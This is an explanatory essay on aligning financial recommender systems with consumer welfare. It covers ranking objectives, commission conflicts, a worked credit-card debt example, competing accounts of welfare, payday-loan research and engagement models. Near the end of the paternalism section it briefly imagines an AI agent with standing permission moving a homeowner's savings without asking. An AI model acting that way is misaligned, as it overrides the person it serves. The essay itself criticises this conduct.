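# Aligning Financial Recommender Systems with Consumer Welfare

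## Financial recommenders and what they are built to maximise

A financial recommender is any system that selects or ranks financial products or actions for a person. Examples include comparison sites that rank credit cards, online robo-advisers that use a formula to pick a portfolio of funds after a short questionnaire, and panels in banking apps that suggest personal loans. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT also became financial recommenders, whether or not anyone designed them for it, once people started asking them which savings account to open or which debt to pay off first.

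The firm that builds or runs a recommender is its provider. The provider chooses the quantity the system maximises, which is called the recommender's objective. The objective might be clicks, products sold, revenue from those sales or, at least in principle, how much better off the consumer ends up. Server logs don't record consumer welfare, so a provider that cares about it has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

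The problem of choosing the objective first drew attention outside finance. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) recount how early recommenders often ranked items by the chance of a click, which favoured attention-grabbing titles over good content. Designers then tried other signals, such as how long a reader stayed on a page. Stray and colleagues call the task of fitting recommendations to the goals of users, designers and society the recommender alignment problem. They warn that a new metric can create a new problem, as when rewarding time in the app reduces clickbait but increases addiction. The stakes per item are higher in finance, where a badly chosen loan can cost a borrower hundreds of dollars a year, while a misleading headline wastes only a few minutes. The borrower may also never learn that a cheaper loan was available.

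### From a catalogue to a ranked list

Most recommenders work in stages. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger, 2025) describes a standard version at Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online shop. The system retrieves candidate products, filters out those that fail strict requirements such as being in stock, scores the rest, and sorts them by score. Financial recommenders work in much the same way but do more filtering, since a lender will not accept every applicant.

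PicPay, a Brazilian finance app with 30 million monthly users, is an example of that filtering. Its home screen has room for 15 suggestions from a catalogue of more than 50,000 items, ranging from tax payments to loans. According to *Rethinking Financial Service Promotion With Hybrid Recommender Systems at PicPay* (Mendonça, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2023), the company's own specialists write the rules on who may see the products it most wants to promote. For a credit card, the rules use the user's credit profile and a risk analysis.

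A statistical model then estimates the probability of some event for each pairing of a person with an eligible product, using records of what similar people did before. PicPay trains a separate model for each promoted product that has enough history. Each model uses 25 facts about the customer, including credit score, age and income, to estimate the probability of a conversion (the customer takes up the offer) within a 90-day window. A provider could train the same kind of model on any event it records, such as a click, a completed application, a dollar of revenue, or a fall in the customer's interest bill.

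The choice of event matters a good deal. Weiss and colleagues trained three models on the same customer and product features, with equal amounts of data, and varied only whether the event was a click, an addition to the basket, or a purchase. They ran all three live for twelve days against a baseline with no scoring model. The purchase model raised the value of sales by more than five times as much as the click model did, while slightly lowering the number of clicks. Switching events takes a few lines of code. The test covered only one shop, which sold lamps and laptops, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about loans or funds. But the mechanism is general, and customers cannot see on the screen which event the shop chose. None of the three events measured whether buyers were happy with what they bought.

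After prediction, the system combines its estimates into one number. Katariya, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *FinTRec*, a paper from a team at the US bank Capital One, publish a formula of this kind for financial services. In slightly simplified notation:

score = *a* × urgency + *b* × P(click) + *c* × P(conversion) × value per conversion

Urgency is a number that the owner of a marketing campaign sets according to how important it is to promote the item now, for instance after a central-bank decision that affects savings rates. P(click) and P(conversion) are the predicted probabilities of a click and a conversion. Value per conversion is the present value of a new account or loan, meaning its future income converted into today's dollars. Product owners choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. They typically pick weights that keep clicks at their historical level and then note how much present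 value rises.

That score does not include the consumer's gain. Katariya and colleagues worry about user experience and warn that ranking by clicks alone would promote low-utility clickbait. They also monitor fraud reports, calls to the bank soon after a session and on-time card payments. These are guardrail metrics, used to detect problems with a new model, but the ranking does not try to improve them. Katariya and colleagues say they monitor them because they may affect regulatory findings. They note in a footnote that the modelling is common across the industry and does not reflect the detailed activities of any specific organisation. The formula is therefore better evidence of how people in the industry frame the problem than of what any one bank's app does today.

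When a recommender sorts items by score, the order itself affects which ones users click. PicPay's team shuffled the 15 suggestions at random for 28,235 users over ten days and found that the first four places could draw up to five times as many clicks as the later ones. Outside that experiment, the app always puts promoted items ahead of regular ones. Promoted items may be new products, profitable products, or steps that lead to later business, such as adding a card to the digital wallet.

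Mendonça and colleagues later tried showing each promoted item less often. Conversions across the whole list rose by 3.2%, with no significant fall for the promoted items, and they took this as a sign of a better customer experience. They may be right, since people saw fewer irrelevant offers. But they mainly measured conversions, and a ruinous personal loan counts the same as a cheap one.

### When the recommender is a chatbot or an agent

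A chatbot does not clearly separate these stages. Its candidates are the products its underlying model learned about in training or finds by searching the web, and it cannot check who is eligible unless the provider connects it to a lender's systems. It may not compute an explicit score, but its answer still ranks products through which ones it mentions, the order it puts them in and how favourably it describes them. Its objective comes from training that rewarded some kinds of answer over others and from any instructions the provider adds before the conversation starts, so an outside auditor has no single formula to inspect.

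The chatbot still has advantages. Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, led a review of AI in consumer finance for its board. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, points out that chatbots, unlike online search, can combine a person's own information with wider knowledge. They can ask whether the person has savings, and can suggest something nobody sells, such as paying down a debt, which a comparison site has little reason to list.

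An agent goes further and carries out the transaction. Mills ranks levels of autonomy by what is left for the human to do. At the lowest level, a person uses AI as a tool. Further along, the AI compares options and recommends while the person decides. It then prepares actions for the person to authorise, and at the highest level it acts continuously within agreed limits while the person watches the results. Each step removes a human check. When a recommender only displays a list, consumers ignore most of what it shows, which limits the damage a bad objective can do. Consumers lose this protection once an agent has standing permission to act, because the agent carries out whatever its objective ranks first.

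An agent also needs accurate data on the consumer's goals. Without it, Mills writes, the agent will "pursue the wrong objective competently". Whoever owns the AI layer between consumers and financial firms may influence which products people see and in what order.

### How providers earn money

Commission, in the broad sense, is any payment to the provider that depends on which product the consumer takes. It includes referral fees, which a lender pays a comparison site when a visitor applies for a card or gets one. These fees differ between products and may be unrelated to how good the product is for the applicant.

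Banks and many apps also earn interest by lending or investing customers' cash at a higher rate than they pay on it, so they profit when customers leave money idle. Card issuers earn interest on balances that customers don't pay off in full. Robo-advisers commonly charge a percentage of the assets they manage, which gives them a reason not to advise clients to withdraw money to repay debt.

Trading apps may receive payment for order flow, which means a wholesale trading firm pays them for sending it their customers' orders. The apps' income then grows with the volume of trading. Advertisers pay for views or clicks even when no sale follows, and some chatbots now carry ads. Subscription income depends least on any particular recommendation, although the provider still wants the subscriber to stay.

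Many firms combine several of these sources of revenue. Robinhood, a US trading app, reported net revenue of $1.27 billion for the third quarter of 2025. About 57% of this ($730 million) came from transactions, $456 million was net interest, and $88 million came from other sources, which grew mainly because of subscriptions. Of the transaction revenue, options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price) brought in $304 million and ordinary shares only $86 million. These figures do not show how Robinhood ranks anything in its app, but they do show that ranking by revenue would pull recommendations towards options. Such a pull is a conflict of interest, which exists when a provider has an interest that could draw its recommendations away from the consumer's interest, whether or not it does.

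### How many people ask AI about money

The best recent figures come from the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, for which the polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a bank account in April 2026. Of these, 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing a pension. The report is unclear about whether the 16% is a share of all consumers or only of the 92% who do any such task, so the share of all adults could be nearer 15%. Among the 69% who had shopped for or used a financial product in the previous year, 17% had used AI to help.

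Most of this use is for explanation, but many people also ask for recommendations. Of those who used AI for personal finance tasks, 61% had asked it to suggest what they should do, and 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. People who used AI when choosing a product usually checked the answer against other sources. A quarter of those who used it to choose a credit card said they followed its suggestion, compared with 14% to 22% for the other five products reported, and they were less likely to check the suggestion against other sources. The sample for each product is small, so these differences may be noise.

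Young investors report much heavier use. The FCA's August 2026 release, *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, covers 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and about two-thirds did so occasionally or regularly. In the whole sample, 56% trusted AI tools, and 44% wrongly believed that the financial information these tools produce is regulated.

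In the April sample, 36% said they would probably or definitely use an AI that only made recommendations, 30% one that asked permission before each action, and 20% one that acted alone within preset goals. The FCA equates that 20% to 11 million adults. The products were hypothetical, so actual use may be higher or lower. In the same survey, 63% were highly concerned that AI would recommend products or actions that benefit companies and not them.

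### One debt, four recommendations

How much depends on the objective is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are invented.

A consumer owes $4,000 on a credit card at 24% and would otherwise carry the whole balance for a year. At simple interest that costs $960. The recommender has four things it could put at the top of the screen:

- Option A is a balance transfer, which moves the debt to a new card charging 0% for the year, for a fee of 3%. The fee is $120, so the consumer saves $840.
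- Option B is a loan at 18% with a 5% fee. Interest of $720 plus a $200 fee comes to $920, a saving of $40.
- Option C is a rewards card. The example simply stipulates that it leaves the consumer $60 worse off, say because the annual fee exceeds the rewards.
- Option D is to repay $500 of the debt from cash sitting idle in a current account. That saves 24% of $500, or $120, if the cash was earning nothing.

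Each option also has a commission and a chance that the consumer accepts it. Multiplying by that chance gives the expected amounts in the last two columns.

| Option | Consumer's gain if accepted | Commission if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected commission | Expected consumer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: balance transfer | $840 | $150 | 5% | $7.50 | $42.00 |
| B: loan | $40 | $400 | 4% | $16.00 | $1.60 |
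| C: rewards card | −$60 | $100 | 12% | $12.00 | −$7.20 |
| D: repay $500 | $120 | $0 | 10% | $0.00 | $12.00 |

A recommender that maximises acceptance picks the rewards card, the only harmful option. One that maximises expected commission picks the loan, which earns $16, compared with $12 for the rewards card and $7.50 for the balance transfer. One that maximises expected consumer gain picks the balance transfer, which gains the consumer $42, compared with $12 for repaying from cash. All three systems use the same products and predictions, and they could be equally accurate.

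Suppose 1,000 people are in this position. If the provider ranks by commission, 40 of them take the loan, the provider collects $16,000 and the borrowers gain $1,600 in total. If it ranks by consumer gain, 50 take the balance transfer, the provider collects $7,500 and the consumers gain $42,000. Switching to consumer gain therefore costs the provider $8,500 and benefits its customers by $40,400, none of which reaches the provider. Option D earns no commission, so a system that ranks by commission would never put it first, even if every consumer would repay the $500.

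If the same system has standing permission to act, it no longer needs consumers to accept each recommendation. Ranking by commission still selects the loan, but now every consumer gets it and saves $40 when they could have saved $840.

The example assumes that the new card issuer approves the transfer and that anyone who declines a suggestion carries on as before. It also treats the options as exclusive, though a sensible person might well do both A and D. The biggest simplification is the column of consumer gains. A provider can fill in the commissions from its contracts and estimate acceptance from its logs, but somebody has to decide what counts as a gain before anyone can estimate it. Dollars saved over one year is only the simplest of several competing definitions.

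## What counts as consumer welfare

Consumer welfare is how well a person's life goes as a result of a financial decision. Dollars saved over a year was a fair measure for the cardholder who owed $4,000, who had no reason to want the dearer options. Many financial decisions are harder to score. Consider three more invented people:

- A borrower takes out a payday loan, a small loan due on her next payday, to repair the car she drives to work. She borrows $373, expects to need the same loan four times in a row, and turns out to be right. At the maximum charges that Indiana allows, she pays about $53 each time, or $214 over eight weeks.
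- An investor puts $100 into a stock that has a 1% chance of being worth $5,000 in a year and a 99% chance of being worth nothing. On average he gets back $50. He knows the odds and enjoys following the price.
- A homeowner has a mortgage at 3% and $10,000 in an insured savings account that pays 4.5%. She uses the savings to pay down the mortgage because she hates owing money. This costs her $150 a year before tax.

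All three know what they are paying, and a bank statement would make all three look foolish. Whether they are worse off depends on which account of welfare one accepts. There are five main candidates:

- On the choice account, people are better off with whatever they choose.
- On the informed-choice account, people are better off with what they would choose if they understood the options and nothing distracted them.
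- On the expected-utility account, each possible result gets a number for how much the person values it, and the best option has the highest average, weighted by probability. The person's attitude to risk shapes the numbers.
- On the financial-outcomes account, welfare is what the records show: fees, arrears (missed payments), the savings buffer, and investment return after costs.
- On the felt well-being account, welfare is how secure and free people feel about their money.

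Standard economics judges people's welfare by what they choose. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Douglas Bernheim traces this approach to three premises: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, stable and coherent preferences govern our judgments, and we choose in order to benefit ourselves. With these premises, economists can treat a question about values as a question of fact. To learn whether someone is better off with a salad than a sandwich, an economist only has to find out which one they would pick.

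Taken literally, though, the choice account makes acceptance a measure of welfare. The rewards card had the highest acceptance rate of the four options, so it would count as benefiting the most people, even though it left its holders $60 worse off.

### Which choices count as evidence

People also choose differently when nothing they care about has changed. PicPay's users, for example, clicked more on whatever was near the top of the list. Behavioural welfare economists try to keep choice as the guide to welfare while accepting that choices conflict in this way.

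Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish options from ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may change what a person does but that someone choosing on the person's behalf should ignore. Examples are the order of a list, the default option, and when the person decides. An analyst first decides which choices to count, a set they call the welfare-relevant domain, and then compares options using only those choices. Option x is unambiguously better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

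Suppose an app offers a cardholder a balance transfer and a rewards card, and the cardholder takes whichever is at the top. If both choices count, neither option is unambiguously better. But suppose a short quiz reveals that the cardholder took the rewards card mistakenly believing that the rewards would exceed the annual fee. The analyst can then discard that choice, and the remaining one favours the transfer.

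Discarding choices is the contentious step. The obvious rule is to discard mistakes, but economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against someone's true preferences, then infer those preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes, which is circular. Bernheim avoids this with a two-part test. The person must have misread the options or their consequences, given the information available, which he calls characterization failure, and must choose differently once the misreading is corrected. Both parts are necessary because people sometimes make the right choice for a bad reason. His example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps in front of a bus. Pulling the visitor back requires no theory of his preferences, and he will probably be grateful.

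Bernheim distinguishes direct judgments, about things we want for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means of getting them. He argues that behavioural economics has discredited some indirect judgments but no direct ones. This distinction suits finance well because most choices between financial products are judgments about means. Hardly anyone wants a balance transfer for its own sake, for example. There is therefore a lot of room to correct these choices without telling anyone what to want.

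But the method often fails to produce a ranking. If someone will pay $3 for an object in one setting and $5 in another, and both choices count, Bernheim concludes that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion never ranks options in a circle (A above B, B above C, and C above A), and that no other criterion that always respects the counted choices can rank more pairs of options. Still, one contrary choice is enough to leave a pair unranked. An economist can accept that, but a recommender has to show one option first, so its designer needs further evidence to choose between them.

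### Attitudes to risk

The expected-utility account can rank products that a person has never seen, which makes it attractive for choosing funds. A common simplified version is:

utility = mean return − (*a*/2) × variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around their average. The number *a* is the person's risk aversion. For example, a growth fund might have a mean return of 7% and a standard deviation of 18%, and a steadier fund 4% and 6%.

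| Risk aversion *a* | Growth fund (7%, 18%) | Steadier fund (4%, 6%) | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.38% | 3.82% | Growth |
| 3 | 2.14% | 3.46% | Steadier |

The growth fund's variance is 0.18², or 0.0324. For someone whose *a* is 3, the penalty is 1.5 × 0.0324, or 4.86 percentage points, which leaves 2.14%. Each figure in the table is the guaranteed return that the person would find as good as the fund. The two funds are equally good for someone whose *a* is about 2.08, because the extra 3 points of mean return then equal (*a*/2) × (0.0324 − 0.0036).

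On $10,000, the wrong fund costs the cautious investor the equivalent of $132 a year and the bolder one $156, even though nobody has misunderstood anything and neither fund is bad. A single ranking of "best funds" will therefore be wrong for some readers, however honestly the provider compiles it. Benchmarks that compare investors' choices with their utility also have to estimate each investor's *a* first.

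That estimate is unreliable. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021) asked payday borrowers to value a coin flip that paid $100 or nothing. The average answer was $42, $8 less than the flip's average payout. This implied risk aversion 3 to 30 times as high as other economists had estimated from bigger decisions, such as buying insurance, by people less short of cash. This measure of risk aversion is not the same as *a*, but a threefold error in *a* is enough to reverse the ranking of the two funds.

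The formula also works badly for two of the three invented people. The investor's stock loses half its value on average and is highly volatile, so no positive *a* can justify it. A negative *a* could, but a recommender using that value would move his pension into the most volatile fund available. He enjoys a $100 bet, which is different from liking risk. The homeowner's two options carry almost no risk, so her attitude to risk cannot explain why she prefers saving 3% to earning 4.5%. A designer could add terms for the fun of gambling and the relief of owing less. The formula would then match informed choice, but nobody could calculate it from returns alone.

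### What the records show and how people feel

Financial outcomes are the easiest of the five to audit. A bank already records fees and missed payments, and it is hard to argue that a customer should want more of either. But the measures can disagree. The homeowner's decision reduces her debt, but it also reduces her savings buffer and her income. Allcott and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier research on access to payday loans. Those studies found good and bad effects across many outcomes, but they gave no way to weigh one outcome against another or to count unmeasured effects.

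The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, based its measure of financial well-being on people's feelings. Its *Financial well-being resources* define financial well-being as the extent to which people feel that they have control over their day-to-day finances, can absorb a financial shock, are on track to meet their goals, and have the freedom to make choices that let them enjoy life. The definition came from interviews with consumers around the country. According to the CFPB's *Financial well-being*, people can have or lack financial well-being regardless of income.

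The bureau's questionnaire turns the answers into a score and is practical to use on a large scale. The National Endowment for Financial Education's *Financial Well-Being in America* (2025) used the short version to survey national samples of US adults in December 2022 and January 2024. The score can reflect feelings of control that account balances don't show. The homeowner may well feel more in control with a smaller mortgage, and that matters to her.

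Bernheim's main doubt about self-reports of this kind is that people filling in a survey weigh things up only to answer a question. People making a choice weigh things up to pick what is best for them, which is also the aim of welfare analysis. Among the practical objections, he finds it particularly troubling that the scales have no units. Each respondent decides what a 4 means, and people who get used to bad circumstances may call them normal. Patients with colostomies report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse the operation. Someone who has carried credit card debt for ten years might rate her finances as fine for the same reason.

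A further problem for a recommender is that people cannot feel a loss they never discover. A borrower who takes an 18% loan without learning that she qualified for a free balance transfer may feel as secure as if she had paid a fair price, and a soothing app could raise her score without saving her any money. Bernheim suggests using such answers as one input for predicting what people would choose if they understood the consequences, rather than treating them as welfare itself. That seems right for financial outcomes too.

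### Payday borrowers who expect to be back

These disagreements have mattered most for policy in the case of payday loans. A typical loan costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, an annual rate of 391%, and most borrowers soon take another. Critics say the loans trap people, who keep borrowing because they wrongly expect to be out of debt soon. Defenders say people pay such prices because they badly need the money. On the informed-choice account, whether the loans serve borrowers' welfare depends largely on whether borrowers expect to take repeat loans.

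Allcott and colleagues tested this in 41 of a large lender's stores in Indiana between January and March 2019. Customers who had just taken out a loan, or were about to, estimated the probability that they would take out another payday loan from any lender within eight weeks. The researchers then checked whether they had, using a state database that covers every payday lender. The main sample was 1,205 borrowers.

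The average borrower predicted a 70% chance of borrowing again. In the control group, which received no reward for staying out of debt, 74% did. Roughly the least experienced quarter of borrowers, those with three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, underestimated their chances by 20 percentage points, while the rest were about right. Learning from experience would explain this, but the researchers did not assign experience at random, so other differences between the groups may contribute.

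The team also asked whether borrowers were happy with the behaviour they predicted for themselves. They offered a reward of $100, payable in about twelve weeks, to anyone who took no payday loan for eight weeks, and measured how much guaranteed money each person would accept instead. The reward works like a gift of $100 plus a $100 rise in the price of borrowing. Borrowers expected it to cut their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%, an average of 60%. For someone with no self-control problem and no aversion to risk, the price rise would therefore cost about 60% of $100, or $60, so the reward would be worth about $40.

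On average, borrowers valued the incentive to avoid borrowing at $52, although their aversion to risk should have pushed the figure below $40. The researchers conclude that borrowers were paying for a reason to borrow less, because they expected to borrow more in the future than they now wanted to. When asked directly, 54% said they would very much like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10% said they would not like it at all.

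People expected the reward to reduce borrowing by 20 points, but it reduced borrowing by only about 4. So experienced borrowers could predict their behaviour in familiar conditions but not under a scheme they had never tried. Recommenders often show people unfamiliar products, and experience with familiar ones may not protect them.

Allcott and colleagues then fed the results into a model of borrowing and repayment to estimate the effects of regulation. With a $500 cap on loan size, borrowers with the measured degree of self-control trouble got 89% to 96% of the benefit that perfectly consistent borrowers would get. A ban made borrowers worse off in the model because it removed a benefit they mostly understood. A tighter cap on loan size also made them worse off. In some versions of the model, limits on repeat borrowing helped people by making them repay sooner, as they had wanted to. Borrowers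 more often thought such limits would be bad for them than good, perhaps because they could not be sure when they would next need cash.

These conclusions depend on which choices count as evidence of welfare. The model takes the borrower's long-run preferences as the standard and treats the extra weight given to the present as an error. Many economists do this, but Bernheim doubts that it is right in general. He points out that people near death tend to regret having worked too much, and that economists who favour long-run preferences may just be successful workaholics who want everyone to be like them. If both the plan to repay and the later decision to borrow again count as evidence, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion cannot rank repaying against borrowing again. Allcott and colleagues think a different standard would probably strengthen their case against most regulation.

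The model also leaves out borrowers who don't know about cheaper credit, which is the most important gap for a recommender. A borrower can correctly predict that a payday loan will cost her $214 and still not know that her credit union would have lent her the money for $20. The experiment is good evidence that most repeat borrowers are realistic about repaying, but much weaker evidence that a payday loan was their best option.

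### The three people compared

| Account | Payday borrower | Investor in the long shot | Homeowner who prepays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Better off | Better off | Better off |
| Informed choice | Better off if no cheaper credit was open to her and she doesn't wish to be held back | Better off, since he knows the odds | Better off if she knows both interest rates and can manage without the savings |
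| Expected utility of money | Depends on what losing the car would have cost | Worse off | Worse off |
| Financial outcomes | $214 in fees, set against wages she might have lost | $50 poorer on average | Less debt, less in savings, $150 a year less income |
| Felt well-being | Unclear: she met the shock but may feel less in control | Probably little change | Probably better off |

Informed choice gives the most sensible answers because it depends on the facts that would change one's mind. If the investor thought his chance of winning was 10%, or the homeowner had forgotten that she would need the $10,000 for a new roof, most people would stop defending their decisions, and under this account the decisions would no longer count as good for them. Under the choice account, they still would. Under the expected-utility and outcomes accounts, the decisions would count as bad even if the investor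 and homeowner had known exactly what they were doing.

Nobody can observe informed choice directly, but a provider can observe fees, arrears and returns. Most people would usually choose lower fees and fewer missed payments, so it makes sense to treat financial outcomes as the default evidence and let a person's informed wishes override them. A good recommender would tell the homeowner about the $150, check that she has enough cash for emergencies, and then help her prepay.

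### Fairness, control and redress

Some consumer advocates think that all of this leaves too much out. In June 2026 the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports proposed a Consumer Welfare Standard for AI in financial services. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* defines consumer welfare as the consumer's "actual financial health, informed autonomy, and fair treatment", and complains that AI systems rarely have it as an explicit target. The standard sets out what these systems owe people under five headings:

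- Information integrity requires accurate, understandable answers that are honest about uncertainty.
- Fair treatment rules out discrimination, exploitative personal pricing and deceptive design.
- Consumer control includes privacy and a right to opt out of decisions made by AI.
- Accountability and remedy covers audits and redress, meaning a way for people to find out what went wrong and have it put right.
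- Systemic responsibility covers matters such as company governance, environmental costs and dependence on outside suppliers.

The organisation supports the standard with a survey of 4,073 US adults from September and October 2025. Of these, 57% said current law does not adequately protect them from the risks of AI in financial services, and 77% wanted a right to opt out of AI-based decisions. When asked which improvements to financial services mattered most, 49% chose stronger data security, 44% lower costs and only 18% faster decisions. Only 15% were comfortable with an AI agent deciding to apply for credit on their behalf. These answers are good evidence of what people want from companies, but they don't settle whether each item is part of welfare, which would require that someone's life go worse without it.

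Fairness looks more like a separate duty than a part of consumer welfare. Suppose two equally creditworthy people each owe $4,000 on a card. A recommender shows one of them the balance transfer, which saves $840, and shows the other only the loan, which saves $40, because it uses a signal that correlates with race. The second person is still $40 better off than with no recommendation, and may never find out about the first. The unfairness lies in how the two people are treated relative to each other, which no measure of one person's welfare captures.

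Redress is mostly a means of restoring welfare after a mistake and giving the provider a reason to make fewer mistakes. It may also reassure customers, but it does little else for those who never have a problem. Control has the best claim to be part of welfare itself. Two of the four elements in the CFPB's definition are about control and freedom, and many people would rather make a slightly worse decision themselves than have a machine make it for them. On the informed-choice account, that preference counts like any other, so someone who is glad to hand over the decision loses nothing by doing so.

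Whether fairness is part of welfare or a separate duty affects how a designer would build the system. If fairness were part of welfare, an objective that added up all the parts could accept some discrimination in return for a large enough saving elsewhere. A duty of fairness would limit what the recommender may do, however large the saving. Consumer Reports calls its dimensions minimum conditions, which fits treating fairness as a duty. It is clearer to define welfare as what the provider should increase, to include control to the extent that the person values it, and to treat fairness and redress as limits on how the provider may increase welfare.

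### The charge of paternalism

A recommender that ranks by welfare rather than popularity can be accused of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. This objection has a long history in consumer credit. In 1787, Jeremy Bentham argued that no adult of sound mind, acting freely and "with his eyes open", should be stopped from borrowing on whatever terms he sees fit.

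Ranking products interferes with people's choices only mildly, if at all. Some product has to go first, and whichever does gets more clicks, so a provider influences the choice even if it doesn't consider welfare. Anyone who wants a payday loan or a long-shot stock can still scroll down to it. Bentham's condition that people choose with their eyes open also leaves a lot of room for informing them. For example, a provider can tell someone that a card's annual fee exceeds its rewards. If they still want the card, then under the informed-choice account they should be allowed to have it.

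*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) accepts a working presumption in favour of people's own choices but argues that evidence about welfare can rebut it. People sometimes choose ends that make their lives worse, and may die early or fall seriously ill for far too little in return. This is hard to deny in extreme cases, such as that of a man who knowingly gambles away his rent. Bernheim replies that when a person understands the consequences and an outsider still disagrees with the choice, the two differ about what makes a good life, and there is no objective basis for siding with the outsider.

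Whichever side is right philosophically, providers have practical reasons to side with Bernheim. Outsiders are often wrong about who is making a mistake. Before publishing their results, Allcott and colleagues asked 103 experts on payday lending and behavioural economics to predict them. The average expert thought borrowers would underestimate their chance of borrowing again by 30 percentage points, but the true figure was 4. A recommender built on the experts' view would have wrongly treated many clear-sighted borrowers as mistaken.

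A provider also has money at stake. A firm that earns a commission on its recommendations benefits from believing it knows what is good for customers, while a firm selling something its customers don't understand benefits from deferring to their choice. Requiring evidence of a specific misunderstanding guards against both kinds of self-serving reasoning. Bernheim and Rangel similarly argue that economists who propose to improve on people's choices should state which choices they are setting aside and, where possible, justify doing so by objective criteria.

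The objection is strongest against agents that act without asking. A homeowner can ignore a ranked list that puts a savings account above prepaying her mortgage. But if an agent with standing permission moves her $10,000 into savings because the account pays 4.5% and her mortgage charges 3%, it has overruled her, and it should have asked first.

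## Why clicks, trades and purchases are poor measures of welfare

Since a provider's logs show what customers do and not how well they fare, even a provider that wants to help has a reason to train its recommender on behaviour. The usual justification is a short argument:

1. People choose what is good for them.
2. The system accurately predicts what each person will choose.
3. So when it recommends what it predicts, it recommends what is good for them.

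The first premise is the choice account of welfare, which the rewards card example already called into question. People sometimes act against their own plans, and they can also choose badly because the outcome depends on something they can't foresee, such as next year's share prices.

A recommender system predicts recorded events such as clicks, which may not be choices about what matters to a consumer's welfare. Someone who taps on a loan offer, for example, may not have compared its interest rate with those of other loans. The screen layout also affects what people tap on, so the system is partly predicting its own influence.

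The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true. A person who was going to buy a fund anyway gains nothing from seeing it at the top of a list, so the recommendation has no counterfactual benefit, meaning no gain compared with what would have happened without it.

### Users who stay longer than they want to

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of people who act against their own plans. They assume the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so greed can't explain any harm it causes. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

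In the model, a user sees a stream of items, one after another. An impulsive part of the mind, system 1, reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one automatically. If not, a forward-looking part, system 2, decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's real ones. The model has four main quantities:

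- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks system 1, which they call moreishness.

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that the user wants to leave, but can't until an item fails to hook system 1. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs *W* in lost time. Therefore:

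session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, the user never opens the app and the session length is zero. The table gives invented examples with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| Better content | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 10 |
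| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 items | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 items | 0 |

The better content and the very moreish content both produce sessions of ten items, but the better content is worth 10 to the user and the moreish content is worth nothing. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish them. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions grow from five items to ten, and then, just past *p* = 5/6, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

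Moreishness isn't always bad. If making items more moreish also makes them more valuable, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, the net value first rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 1/2, where sessions average six items. But a designer who maximized engagement would extend sessions to about 13.6 items, by which point the net value would have fallen to zero.

The model is about posts and videos, and it has not been tested against data here. But trading apps resemble it fairly closely, since a price alert or a list of stocks with moving prices gives users one more thing to tap. The payday borrowers who valued a reason to borrow less also seem to have had a system 2 trying to restrain a system 1. Finance may be worse in one respect, because someone who overpays for a loan may never find out, and the provider may never lose that customer. Users in the model know roughly what a visit to the app is worth,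 so they eventually abandon a bad app. The model also assumes that the long-run self is right, which Bernheim disputes.

### What investors buy and what makes money

Most people who buy investments want to make money, so their purchases might show which investments are worth recommending. Sanz-Cruzado, McCreadie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investors Are (Not) Always Right*, using records from a large European financial institution. The data cover 29,090 customers, 806 assets (stocks, bonds and funds) and 388,049 transactions in the Greek market from January 2018 to November 2022.

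Researchers commonly evaluate an investment recommender by checking either whether customers later bought what it recommended or whether the recommended assets rose in price. If customers were good investors, a system that did well on the first test would tend to do well on the second, and developers could simply predict purchases.

The paper first proves that recommendations that match customers' purchases are not guaranteed to make money. In a simple example, a market has two assets, one about to rise and one about to fall, and a recommender can name only one. Of four possible customers, one will buy only the rising asset, one only the falling asset, one both and one neither. Whichever asset the recommender names, two of the four will buy it. On average, the recommendation therefore matches purchases equally well whether or not it makes money.

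The general proof covers any number of assets and lists of any fixed length. The correlation between the two kinds of score is exactly zero over all possible pairings of a customer with a list, and Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues conclude that the measures are independent. But the proof weights every possible customer equally, and real customers are not a random draw from that set, so only data can show how the scores relate in practice.

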